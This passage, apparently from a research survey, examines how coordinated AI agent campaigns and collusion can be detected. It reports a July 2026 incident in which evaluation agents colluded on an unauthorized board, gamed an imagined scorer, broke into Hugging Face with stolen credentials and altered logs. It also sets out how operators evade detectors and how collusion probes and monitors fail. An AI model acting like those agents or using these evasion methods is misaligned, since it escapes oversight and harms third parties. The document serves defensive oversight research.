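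One of several detectors tested compares the meaning of posts. It converts each post into a list of numbers, so that paraphrases and translations get similar lists, and looks for close matches within six hours.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it catches | AUROC | Change by the operator | AUROC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
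| Links | Every post has the same link | 1.00 | Leave the link out | About chance |
| Timing | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread the posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vaguely worded post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

With a language model, the first three changes take almost no effort. Comparing meanings remained much more effective, but its AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 for quiet campaigns overstates its practical value, because on average at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, a threshold that caught 80 percent of the campaign also wrongly flagged about 30 percent of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, but none of the Israeli ones. Channels that relayed the same sources as one another were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

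Antonakaki and Ioannidis then put campaigns into a simulation in which the same language model played 100 of the real channels. Comparing meanings now gave an AUROC of about 0.6, close to guessing. To catch 80 percent of the campaign, the detector had to flag more than half of the innocent channels, because they had become so alike. With no campaign present, the median channel's similarity score was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times higher.

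The fake channels' higher posting volume in the simulation may also have contributed. They posted about 45 ordinary messages a day, compared with ten in the other test, alongside the same four campaign posts. The detector divides the number of matching posts by the channels' volume, so the extra messages alone would have made the campaign's ties about 3.5 times weaker. That is much smaller than the 40-fold change in the background, but the researchers didn't vary the two separately.

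The simulation is probably close to a worst case because every agent ran on the same open model from 2024, read much the same news and remembered nothing beyond the last six hours. Agents with different models, owners and memories should vary more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis treat the sameness as a flaw in their simulation of Telegram, and it is one, but a real agent network would also have some of it.

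### Baselines for each model

Overseers can correct for this by measuring how similar unrelated agents on the same model are and flagging only pairs that are more similar than that. In the example above, if unrelated pairs coincide 10 percent of the time, raising the threshold from five coincidences to 12 brings the share of unrelated pairs flagged back to 0.3 percent.

The higher threshold also misses more pairs of agents under common control. If such pairs coincide 20 percent of the time, the old threshold would catch 98 percent of them and the new one only 29 percent. Watching until each pair has had 200 chances to coincide, with a threshold of 33, catches roughly 90 percent and keeps false alarms at about 0.3 percent, but it gives the agents four times as long to do damage.

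An overseer would need many baselines, because behavior depends on the framework (the software that connects a model to its tools and tells it when to act) as well as the model. Five models and four frameworks make 20 combinations and 210 kinds of pair, some too rare to measure well. The baselines would also go out of date whenever the agents' instructions changed, as they repeatedly did on Moltbook.

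Strangers on a public forum may misreport which model they use. An operator could claim the model with the highest baseline, or run its agents on the most popular model with default settings so that they blend in with other agents. The overseer also needs a sample of agents known to be unrelated. An ordinary sample from Moltbook would contain a lot of spam, which would raise the baseline and make spam look normal.

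No published study appears to have tested baselines for how similar unconnected agents are. Such baselines should work best inside a company, which knows what each of its agents runs on and can run unconnected copies to measure their similarity.

### Conventions that nobody ordered

Even a baseline measured on isolated copies may be too low, because agents that can see one another also imitate one another. The clearest evidence comes from a small German wiki. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a series of timed questions discovered that they could edit the wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Without being asked to cooperate, agents that had reached a later question posted the question and how they had answered it, so that others could prepare.

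De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analyzed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames. They found that agents tended to choose an option about as often as it appeared among the recent examples they could see. For instance, if six of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout", about 20 percent of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. Although the agents could choose any name, "Open" appeared in 432 of the names and "AI" in 409, and only 6 percent of the name parts they used were new.

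The wording of posts followed a similar rule. Some pages labeled the fourth question "R4" and others "#4", and new writers mostly used whichever form was already on the page. When the page and the latest edits elsewhere used different forms, agents followed the page 72 percent of the time. As a result, labels became consistent within each page but varied between pages.

An investigator who saw the matching names and jargon on such a page might conclude that somebody had scripted the whole group. Grouping these agents would have been correct, since they all belonged to one operator and were cooperating, but inferring a plan would have been a mistake. On a forum with many owners, the same copying could make agents with unrelated owners look like they belonged to one operator.

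Copying is hard to separate from shared habits, even with unusually good records. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) found that the wiki's agents settled on common formats within a day, and used the request log to see which pages they had requested beforehand. Among newcomers whose first page contained none of the standard coordination labels, 40.2 percent of those who later used a label had previously requested another page containing one, compared with 31.7 percent of those who never used a label. Lütje first took this difference as a sign that the labels had spread through reading, but withdrew that interpretation because the agents chose which pages to request and may already have shared the habit.

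Controlled experiments strengthen the case that copying is part of the explanation. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) used agents with the same model and prompt, and found that they followed each other's past choices more strongly when they saw more of them. In a search game, *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that language-model agents copied one another more than human players did and quickly lost their variety. They also copied rather indiscriminately, with a correlation of 0.25 between how much an agent copied and how well it scored, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for simple statistical learners. The baseline for a model therefore depends on what the platform shows its agents, so redesigning the feed could change it.

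Agents with a common goal can re-share one another's posts far more often than chance would predict. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, ten of which were instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag but not told how to coordinate. In the simplest version, the ten didn't know who the others were, yet 82 percent of their re-shares were of one another's posts. Choosing agents at random would have given about 18 percent, since nine of the other 49 agents were campaigners. Telling the ten who their teammates were raised the figure to 96 percent. Adding regular strategy discussions didn't raise it further (94 percent).

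In this simulation, similarity did distinguish the campaigners. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 or higher, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents, and they were much more likely to re-share the same posts. These agents did little except campaign, whereas campaign posts made up only about 8 percent of what the fake Telegram channels published, which may explain why the two simulations had different results. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, but their result suggests that agents with the same assignment will look coordinated whether or not they have agreed to coordinate, including a sales team's honest agents.

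### Timing

Timing methods assume that unrelated accounts seldom act at the same moment, but on Moltbook they often do. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of the site's first nine days, found that the first comment on a post typically came after 16 seconds. Activity also peaked during American and European business hours, so unrelated agents will overlap simply because their owners live in the same time zone.

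A rule that looks for several agents acting within a few minutes will flag many coincidences, and its results may depend heavily on the settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues raised the minimum from five agents to seven within five minutes, they found slightly more episodes (3,211 against 3,040), although a stricter rule would normally find fewer. Li used the regularity of a single agent's posts to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting, but this doesn't show which agents act together.

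Repeated coincidences are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues divided the nine days into about 1,300 ten-minute windows. The agents VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness were both active in 61 of the 64 windows in which at least one of them was active. Chance can't explain that, but a shared schedule could. Agents run by two strangers might overlap just as closely if their software runs at the same minutes past the hour. The closely timed comments of the four accounts that flooded Moltbook are harder to explain innocently, because these accounts also kept choosing the same posts. The Telegram test showed that an operator who knows about such methods can still avoid detection by spreading the activity over several hours.

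### Network position

Accounts under common control often interact mostly with one another. The fox8 bots followed each other in a dense cluster, and 0.2 percent of the possible pairs among them had exchanged a reply. The figure was 0.016 percent among the other accounts that had posted the ChatGPT phrase, which Yang and Menczer chose for comparison because these people at least shared an interest in AI.

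This signal might work even better on Moltbook than on Twitter. Agents on Moltbook rarely reply to one another, so a group that kept doing so would stand out, at least until a change in their instructions made such exchanges normal. Companies, however, assign agents to teams that are supposed to talk mostly among themselves, so the same pattern would be expected there.

Records of who read whom could also help distinguish a campaign's members from the agents it has persuaded, which is harder when agents are similar. In some runs of the Telegram simulation, innocent channels followed the fake ones, and within a week 10 to 15 of them had published their own versions of the campaign's claims. In runs where no innocent channels followed the campaign, none did this. The detector flagged many of the persuaded channels as campaign members. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account history and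 the direction of influence to distinguish the two groups, but they didn't test this.

### Shared infrastructure and common benefit

The fox8 bots were finally identified through three websites they promoted, not through their writing or timing. The same owner had registered all three sites within two days of each other, and they shared a design and an IP address. This evidence would have been just as good if people had written every tweet.

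On an agent network, sharing a model provider or a cloud host is very weak evidence that two agents have the same operator. More specific traces, such as a payment card, a recovery phone number or a private access key, should still be useful, since suppliers don't give the same one to thousands of customers. This is an inference from how these things work, and nobody seems to have measured how often unrelated agents share each kind of trace.

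Looking for a common beneficiary has similar strengths, but the beneficiary isn't always obvious from the posts. The largest coordinated operation that Zhang and colleagues report on Moltbook consisted of 2,411 identical posts under 136 names, each containing a command to create a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. They regard it as manipulation, but the command is short and has a fixed format, so 136 separate speculators would have posted the same text. An overseer could tell which it was by checking whether the tokens went to one wallet or many.

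The same caution applies to their estimate that 13.7 percent of Moltbook's agents belonged to coordinated campaigns. An agent counted if it showed any of four signs, including posting the same text as another agent and replying to its own posts. Agents running on the same model may well produce the same short text independently, and an agent that replies to itself isn't coordinating with anyone. Some other evidence is much better. One group of 141 agents shared the name coalition_node_ followed by different numbers, which strongly suggests a single owner.

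Coordination sometimes has no identifiable beneficiary. On the German wiki, Lütje reconstructed 510 groups of agents whose progress through the test left some trace, and found no robust link between coordinating and getting further. The traces were incomplete, so the agents may have gained something, but asking who profited would have given an investigator little evidence to start from.

### What could replace "inauthentic"?

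Facebook's rule against inauthentic behavior depended on fake accounts, so it would miss agents that openly say what they are. The word "inauthentic" can still describe an agent that lies about who owns it or who is paying, or a person who poses as an agent, but it no longer covers many of the cases an overseer would worry about.

Ten agents on a forum might recommend the same web-hosting company while that company secretly runs all ten. Other agents that read the forum before buying on their owners' behalf would then count one opinion ten times, which is the Sybil problem in its original form. A rule against undisclosed common control would prohibit this whether or not any of the ten had claimed to be human. It would still allow a company to run ten agents that it labels as its own.

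The ten agents might instead have ten different owners, all paid by the company. No one would then control all ten, and they might not share infrastructure either. Readers wouldn't know about the payments, so the rule would have to require agents to disclose sponsorship, much as advertising rules do for people. The evidence would be in the payments or in the agents' private instructions, which the operator of a public forum usually can't see.

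The agents may also agree without anyone controlling or paying them, either because their shared model favors this company or because nine of them copied the earliest recommendation. No one has hidden anything, but readers still mistake one opinion for ten, and a better company may lose customers. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that aligned behavior on human networks also often comes from viral trends and shared identity, and calls for separating it from deliberate coordination. An overseer needs that distinction to assign blame, but the decision to step in depends more on the harm, which the overseer would have to measure.

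Measuring harm is the most demanding of these standards. The closest existing attempt is probably the exposure measure that Mukherjee and colleagues used on Moltbook, but it relied on only 31 snapshots of the site's feeds, and exposure doesn't show that damage occurred. In a market, comparing the prices that similar buyers paid could come closer. Anthropic noticed this way that employees with a weaker model got worse deals. But such a comparison reveals a loss only after it has happened, and it doesn't show who, if anyone, was responsible.

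Undisclosed common control seems the best direct replacement for "inauthentic" as a criterion, because it is a question of fact and points to an operator who can be held responsible. It would miss conventions that spread when agents copy one another, so an overseer would also need some measure of harm. No platform appears to have tried either criterion as a rule for agents, so both proposals rest on argument.

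### Verdicts on the signals

| Signal | What it assumed | On an agent network | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of automation | Most accounts belong to people | Useless for finding harm | Argument: nearly every account is automated |
| Writing style | Bots write differently from everyone else | Useless for finding harm, though it may help identify a model | Experiments on fox8 for its weakness on Twitter; argument for agent networks |
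| Account history | Bots have newer, emptier accounts | Weak, especially on a new network | Argument; the experiment used old Twitter bots |
| Timing | Unrelated accounts seldom act together | Single bursts mean little; tight, repeated coincidences still help until operators spread out their posts | Experiment for evasion; observation of Moltbook for the rest |
| Similar behavior | Unrelated accounts make different choices | Fails with thresholds set for people; baselines for each model might restore part of it | Experiments for the failure; argument for the remedy |
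| Network position | Accounts under common control mostly deal with one another | Useful where exchanges are rare, but new instructions can change what is normal | Observation of fox8 and a simulation; argument for real agent networks |
| Shared infrastructure | Unrelated accounts seldom share technical traces | Common suppliers mean little; private traces such as payment cards should still work | Argument, supported by the fox8 case |
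| Benefit to a common party | Somebody gains from the accounts' activity | Still useful when the gain can be traced, but misses groups that serve nobody | Argument, supported by the fox8 case |

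## What can an overseer with access to the agents themselves detect?

A company that runs its own agents has much better evidence than researchers studying Twitter bots, who had to judge accounts mostly by their public posts. The company can keep a transcript of every run, with the agent's instructions, everything the agent wrote and the results its tools returned. Transcripts often include a chain of thought, the text in which current models work through a problem before acting. Server logs separately record commands and network connections. A company that runs the model itself, instead of renting access to it, can also record activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

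The company already knows who operates the agents, but it still has to find out which of them act together and whether they are doing harm. In July 2026 OpenAI had most of this evidence about its own agents, yet it didn't learn that they had attacked another company until a week after the attack ended.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a secret string as proof. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox.

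METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined the records with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI hadn't authorized. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages.

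Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had.

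Instead, hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the scorer they imagined. Some thought that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold clues about how the scorer worked. On July 10 one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents broke into the company's systems. About 700 took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

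METR could also study why agents joined, while researchers studying Twitter bots had to guess. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected the results to help everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 percent joined quickly.

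### The group's structure

The overseer had direct evidence of contact here, because one agent's transcript showed it writing a message and another's showed it reading that message. These agents should have had no contact, so a single exchange was reason enough to investigate. A similarity network would have been of little use, since the agents ran on just two models and were all working on the same benchmark.

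The messages show that one agent became a major coordinator after taking over the work of the agent that had started the board, which had the same task but less of its budget left. While it was active, the new coordinator sent about 10 percent of assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent by July 11, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. METR calls these shares uncertain because they depend on automatic classification of the messages.

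Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. Counting only the coordinator's own messages would probably have underestimated its reach.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a shared file, ask others to hold off changing it, or veto a plan. In one team, a file needed replacing, but its owner had stopped responding. A teammate looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. But another agent announced a riskier plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes, which was too short for anyone to reply.

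Written reasoning can also show how such habits spread, which the request logs from the German wiki couldn't. On the July board, two agents separately came up with the idea of a personal mailbox. About eight hours after the second did, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention.

We can't tell whether removing only the coordinators would have stopped the attack. The eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped running by early on July 12, and activity then fell sharply. But activity might have fallen anyway, because many other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and the attack had turned up little about the scorer.

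### Who noticed, and when?

OpenAI's account shows that staff saw parts of the problem well before the attack.

| Date | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no immediate response |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
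| July 4–5 | An internal service failed under heavy agent activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It locked the agents out and went public on July 16 |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security tool detected unusual activity connected with the rebuilt service | OpenAI began investigating and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
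| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The companies found that they were investigating the same incident |

Each company had information the other lacked. Hugging Face correctly reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. OpenAI had the transcripts but didn't know there had been an attack. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

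Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days it would normally have taken. The company first tried commercial models for this work, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

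From late June onward, the alerts at OpenAI came from ordinary security and reliability monitoring. OpenAI also had software that monitored models' reasoning, but it mainly covered staff use of coding agents rather than research runs like these. OpenAI has since extended it and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This seems plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but it is the company's own estimate, and OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate.

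An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On June 27 responders already knew that agents were using a message board, but the run continued. OpenAI says that a week later the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule requires a monitor with a very low false positive rate. If a company launches 30,000 runs and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff must rule out 30 false alarms.

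Counting messages would also have been a poor warning. When OpenAI reviewed part of the main model's training, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Even with this access, the investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves. METR had about 1,300 of them, many millions of words or word fragments long, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

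The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, they didn't clearly describe this as deceptive.

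GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule out that it had. An overseer could reduce this risk by using an unrelated model for the analysis or having several models check one another. METR's investigators checked excerpts by hand, though they often needed a lot of context to understand them.

The records were also incomplete. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main board. Some agents had communicated elsewhere, and many transcripts were missing short stretches. Agents also tried to alter records of what they had done, so an overseer can't assume that every log is accurate.

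OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says any important removals are noted in the report. The investigation did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. The account of who noticed what therefore comes mostly from the companies.

The agents' openness made the investigation much easier. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer and wrote about it freely. A group that doesn't put its plans into words would be harder to find this way, and research on activations is largely about that case.

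### Combining probes from several agents

A probe is a small classifier that looks at a model's activations instead of its words. Researchers had already used probes to detect lying by a single model. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, extended the method to groups:

1. They had agents play members of a committee and secretly told some of them to collude. The committees covered 50 scenarios, on subjects such as hiring and medical ethics.
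2. They trained a probe to distinguish the activations of the colluding agents from those of the honest ones.
3. In a new discussion, the probe gives every agent a score.
4. A rule combines these scores into one score for the whole group.

The last step is difficult because the overseer doesn't know how many agents are colluding. The simplest rule takes the highest individual score. Another compares groups of suspects with everyone else. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use this formula for a suspected group:

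group score = (average score of the suspects − average score of the others) / √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of others).

The program looks for the group with the highest result. Suppose five agents, A to E, have scores of 2.2, 1.8, 0.3, 0 and −0.3. For any given size, the best group consists of the agents with the highest scores, so there are only four groups to check:

| Suspects | Their average | Average of the others | Group score |
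|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| A and B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.19 |
| A, B and C | 1.43 | −0.15 | 1.73 |
| A, B, C and D | 1.08 | −0.30 | 1.23 |

The program would name A and B. It would raise an alarm only if 2.19 were higher than the scores of nearly all honest groups.

Rose and colleagues took probes trained on the committees and tested them on quite different tasks. The hardest was a blackjack game in which colluding players secretly signaled each other. Language models that read the transcripts couldn't tell the colluding games from the honest ones unless they had seen examples. Claude Sonnet, given a few examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The best combination rule using activations had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of the four models tested.

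These figures somewhat overstate how well an overseer would do. No single rule was best across all the tasks and models, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The agents also had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues' detectors worked only partly in environments where other researchers had seen collusion arise without instructions. In one of these environments, the agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a transcript monitor would have had almost nothing to find.

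### A monitor for simulated auctions

A detector trained on known collusion may miss new kinds, as classifiers trained on old bots missed new ones. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, trained their main monitor only on ordinary communication. They studied agents that pass each other their internal states instead of text, which is faster but leaves nothing in the public transcript. In their simulated auction, a cartel of bidders tried to keep prices down.

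The monitor checks each private message in three steps. It first measures how much the message differs from ordinary ones in the same context. Next, it estimates how far the message pushed the receiver toward a harmful choice. Finally, it breaks the agents' internal states down into simpler features and looks for any that rarely or never occur in ordinary communication. Each step has a threshold that 95 percent of ordinary messages stay below, and only messages that exceed it go on to the next step.

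The middle step compares the receiver's likely bids with those in a matched run, preferably one in which the message never arrived:

influence = max(0, average bid without the message − average bid with it) + 5 × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the message changed the probabilities of the different bids. Suppose a bidder would be equally likely to bid $100 or $80 without the message, but with it has a 20 percent chance of bidding $100 and an 80 percent chance of bidding $80. The average bid falls from $90 to $84, and D is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. The influence is 6 + 5 × 0.19, or about 7.

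When all agents ran on the same model, the monitor had an average AUROC of 0.993 across four models, but this fell to 0.854 with pairs of different models. The separate steps averaged only 0.76 to 0.81 on identical models, so combining them helped a lot.

The experiment made detection easier in some ways. The researchers told the receiving agents to expect a private message and work out its strategic intent. The cases to be detected also included collusion in ordinary text, so the 0.993 doesn't measure how well the monitor finds hidden messages alone. The middle step needs a matched run for each decision. The researchers had these ready in a simulation, but a company would have to repeat real decisions with the private channel blocked.

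Kaur and colleagues also tested auctions with up to 100 bidders, where the AUROC stayed at 0.917 or higher. They calculate that the monitor had to check at most about 0.2 percent of the 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs. That figure counts only the cartel's scheduled exchanges, so an overseer who doesn't know which bidders belong to the cartel would have to check many more pairs.

### When the agents belong to different organizations

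In an open market, nobody can read the activations or private instructions of every agent. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that would use only messages, tool calls and their timing, or perhaps only some of these. Its example is a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers secretly agree on who will win each round. Every bid looks reasonable, and the platform can't inspect the suppliers' models.

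The detector would look for statistical connections between what agents do and who wins across many rounds. To test whether a pattern depends on who the agents are, it would shuffle their identities and check whether the pattern disappears. It would also compare the agents' wording, timing and tool use with those of ordinary agents. It would set its alarm threshold so that no more than, say, 1 percent of groups known to be honest trigger an alarm.

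The shuffling test assumes that agents are interchangeable when nobody is colluding, but real suppliers differ. A company with lower costs will win more often without any agreement, and shuffling would erase that pattern just as it erases a collusive one. The detector would therefore need a good record of how honest suppliers with similar costs behave. Outside observers face the same baseline problem with similar agents.

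Ghanem writes that no detector of this kind can do better than chance if agents share little enough information in each round. How well the detector works above that limit is unknown, because the results in the paper are placeholders rather than measurements. Ghanem also notes that current methods largely miss coordination that extends over several sessions.

### Did the agents collude, or had someone told them to?

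A monitor's score in a simulation depends on which groups of agents the researchers compare. In most earlier tests of activation monitors, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A monitor could therefore score well by recognizing the instruction, even if it couldn't tell whether an agent had followed it.

Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark to separate these possibilities. Groups of three to eight agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. In 1,000 discussions, some members have secret instructions to push for an option the evidence doesn't support. The innocent comparison groups include agents that coordinate privately for an honest purpose and agents that receive the collusion instruction but refuse it.

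The researchers rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that looks for agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged these shares of agents:

| Type of agent | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluding | 88% |
| Told to collude but refused | 85% |
| Coordinating honestly in private | 76% |
| No special instructions | 19% |

This detector flags honest teams almost as often as colluding ones, so a company couldn't use it on a fleet of cooperating agents. Rose and colleagues' probe method also performed at about chance in telling colluding agents from those that refused (AUROC 0.46).

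Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with all these innocent groups as negative examples. It separated colluding agents from refusing ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusing agents' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe had apparently relied mostly on the prompt, though removing text also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop. On two other models and a code review task, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

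To isolate the decision, they gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices kept an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal, so the activations do contain some information about the decision. The table compares monitors on all 1,000 attempts, just before the vote:

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' method, retrained | 0.78 | 6% |
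| Best language model reading the public discussion | 0.67 | 25% |
| Probe trained with the innocent groups | 0.99 | 86% |
| Probe trained mainly on agents' choices | 0.91 | 45% |

The last probe, with an AUROC of 0.91, is the closest to what an overseer wants. But if one discussion in 100 involved collusion, then with a recall of 45 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, only about 31 percent of the discussions it flagged would involve collusion. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents coordinating in private. Mohsin and Rahman think it detects private agreement more than secret intent, which limits its use in a company that wants its agents to agree on things.

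Recognizing instructions can still be useful, for example if an outsider has slipped one into an agent's input without the overseer's knowledge. Goals can also enter through training. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents and left it out of all the prompts, their probe separated those agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the original threshold, the probe flagged 21 percent of the groups with honestly trained agents, so a company would have to reset the threshold using its own honest agents.

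### The same mistakes as in bot research

Some of these problems closely resemble the flaws in the old bot datasets. The committee simulation had an equivalent of the "earthquake" test, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option. The rule had an AUROC of 0.990 because the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if every colluder voted for that option, but it detected nothing before the vote.

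Very simple features worked surprisingly well in both fields. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluding agents from agents without special instructions with an AUROC of 0.883. When it had to separate colluding agents from agents that had refused to collude, its AUROC was only 0.542. These results are a good reason to compare every new monitor with a crude one, and to include innocent agents that resemble the guilty ones in the tests.

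Mohsin and Rahman found another way to misread a comparison. Probes easily beat monitors that read the public discussion, but the discussion lacked evidence that even a better monitor would have needed. In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder had argued for the target option in public before the vote. At a 1 percent false positive rate, even a classifier that used every member's public position in every round found only 5 percent of attempts.

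Collusion researchers have one advantage over bot researchers because they create the agents. They know what each agent received and can add a missing comparison group by running more simulations. But a simulation guarantees correct labels only for the collusion its designers thought of. Here one person wrote all the scenarios, and the largest groups had eight agents, compared with hundreds in the July attack.

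When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to another team's examples of collusion that arose without instructions, it did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). A simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly. The July agents also colluded without being told to and were similarly open about it, so for a group like theirs a company would probably learn more from reading the transcripts than from probing activations.

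## How can identity, entry costs and penalties work for agents?

The host of an open forum or market can't read the transcripts of strangers' agents, but it can decide who may join, what an account costs and what operators lose if their agents do harm. These measures achieve little if an operator can freely return under a new name, a problem Douceur analyzed in 2002.

### Why puzzles and vouching don't stop Sybil accounts

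Without a trusted authority, a host has to test newcomers itself or let existing members vouch for them. Douceur worked out the limits of both methods.

A host might test each account by having it solve a computing puzzle or store a large file, a task that uses most of a weak computer's capacity. An operator with 1,000 times the capacity of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members. The host also has to test all accounts at the same time. Otherwise even a weak computer can pass as any number of members by reusing its capacity for each test.

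Vouching has similar flaws. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with three accounts can let in as many more as it wants. Members also have to coordinate the times at which they test newcomers. If 3,000 honest members don't, one weak computer could obtain 1,000 accounts by approaching a different three members for each.

Agents make these tests even less practical. Anyone can rent a thousand computers for an hour, and a puzzle hard enough to deter them would shut out everyone who runs an agent on a laptop. So hosts usually depend on some authority, even if they don't think of it as one. Douceur points out that a system that identifies computers by internet address relies on whoever hands out the addresses. Moltbook relied in the same way on X, where accounts are cheap, because owners claimed their agents by posting there.

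### How SybilRank uses friendships

A social network also knows who is connected to whom. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, used this information to rank accounts by how likely they are to be fake. Their program, SybilRank, works like this:

1. Staff check a few accounts in each large community by hand. The genuine ones become seeds.
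2. The program divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds.
3. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share of theirs.
4. The program stops early, after a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts. For 11 million accounts, log₂ gives about 24 rounds.
5. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Staff then inspect accounts from the bottom up.

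An account's trust is proportional to the chance that a random walk ends there, if the walk starts at a random seed and moves to a random friend in each round. If few friendships connect real accounts to fakes, a short walk will seldom cross between them.

In an invented example, the real accounts A, B, C and D are all friends with one another, and so are the fakes X, Y and Z. D is also friends with X. A is the only seed and starts with 108 units of trust.

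| Account | Friends | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final trust per friend |
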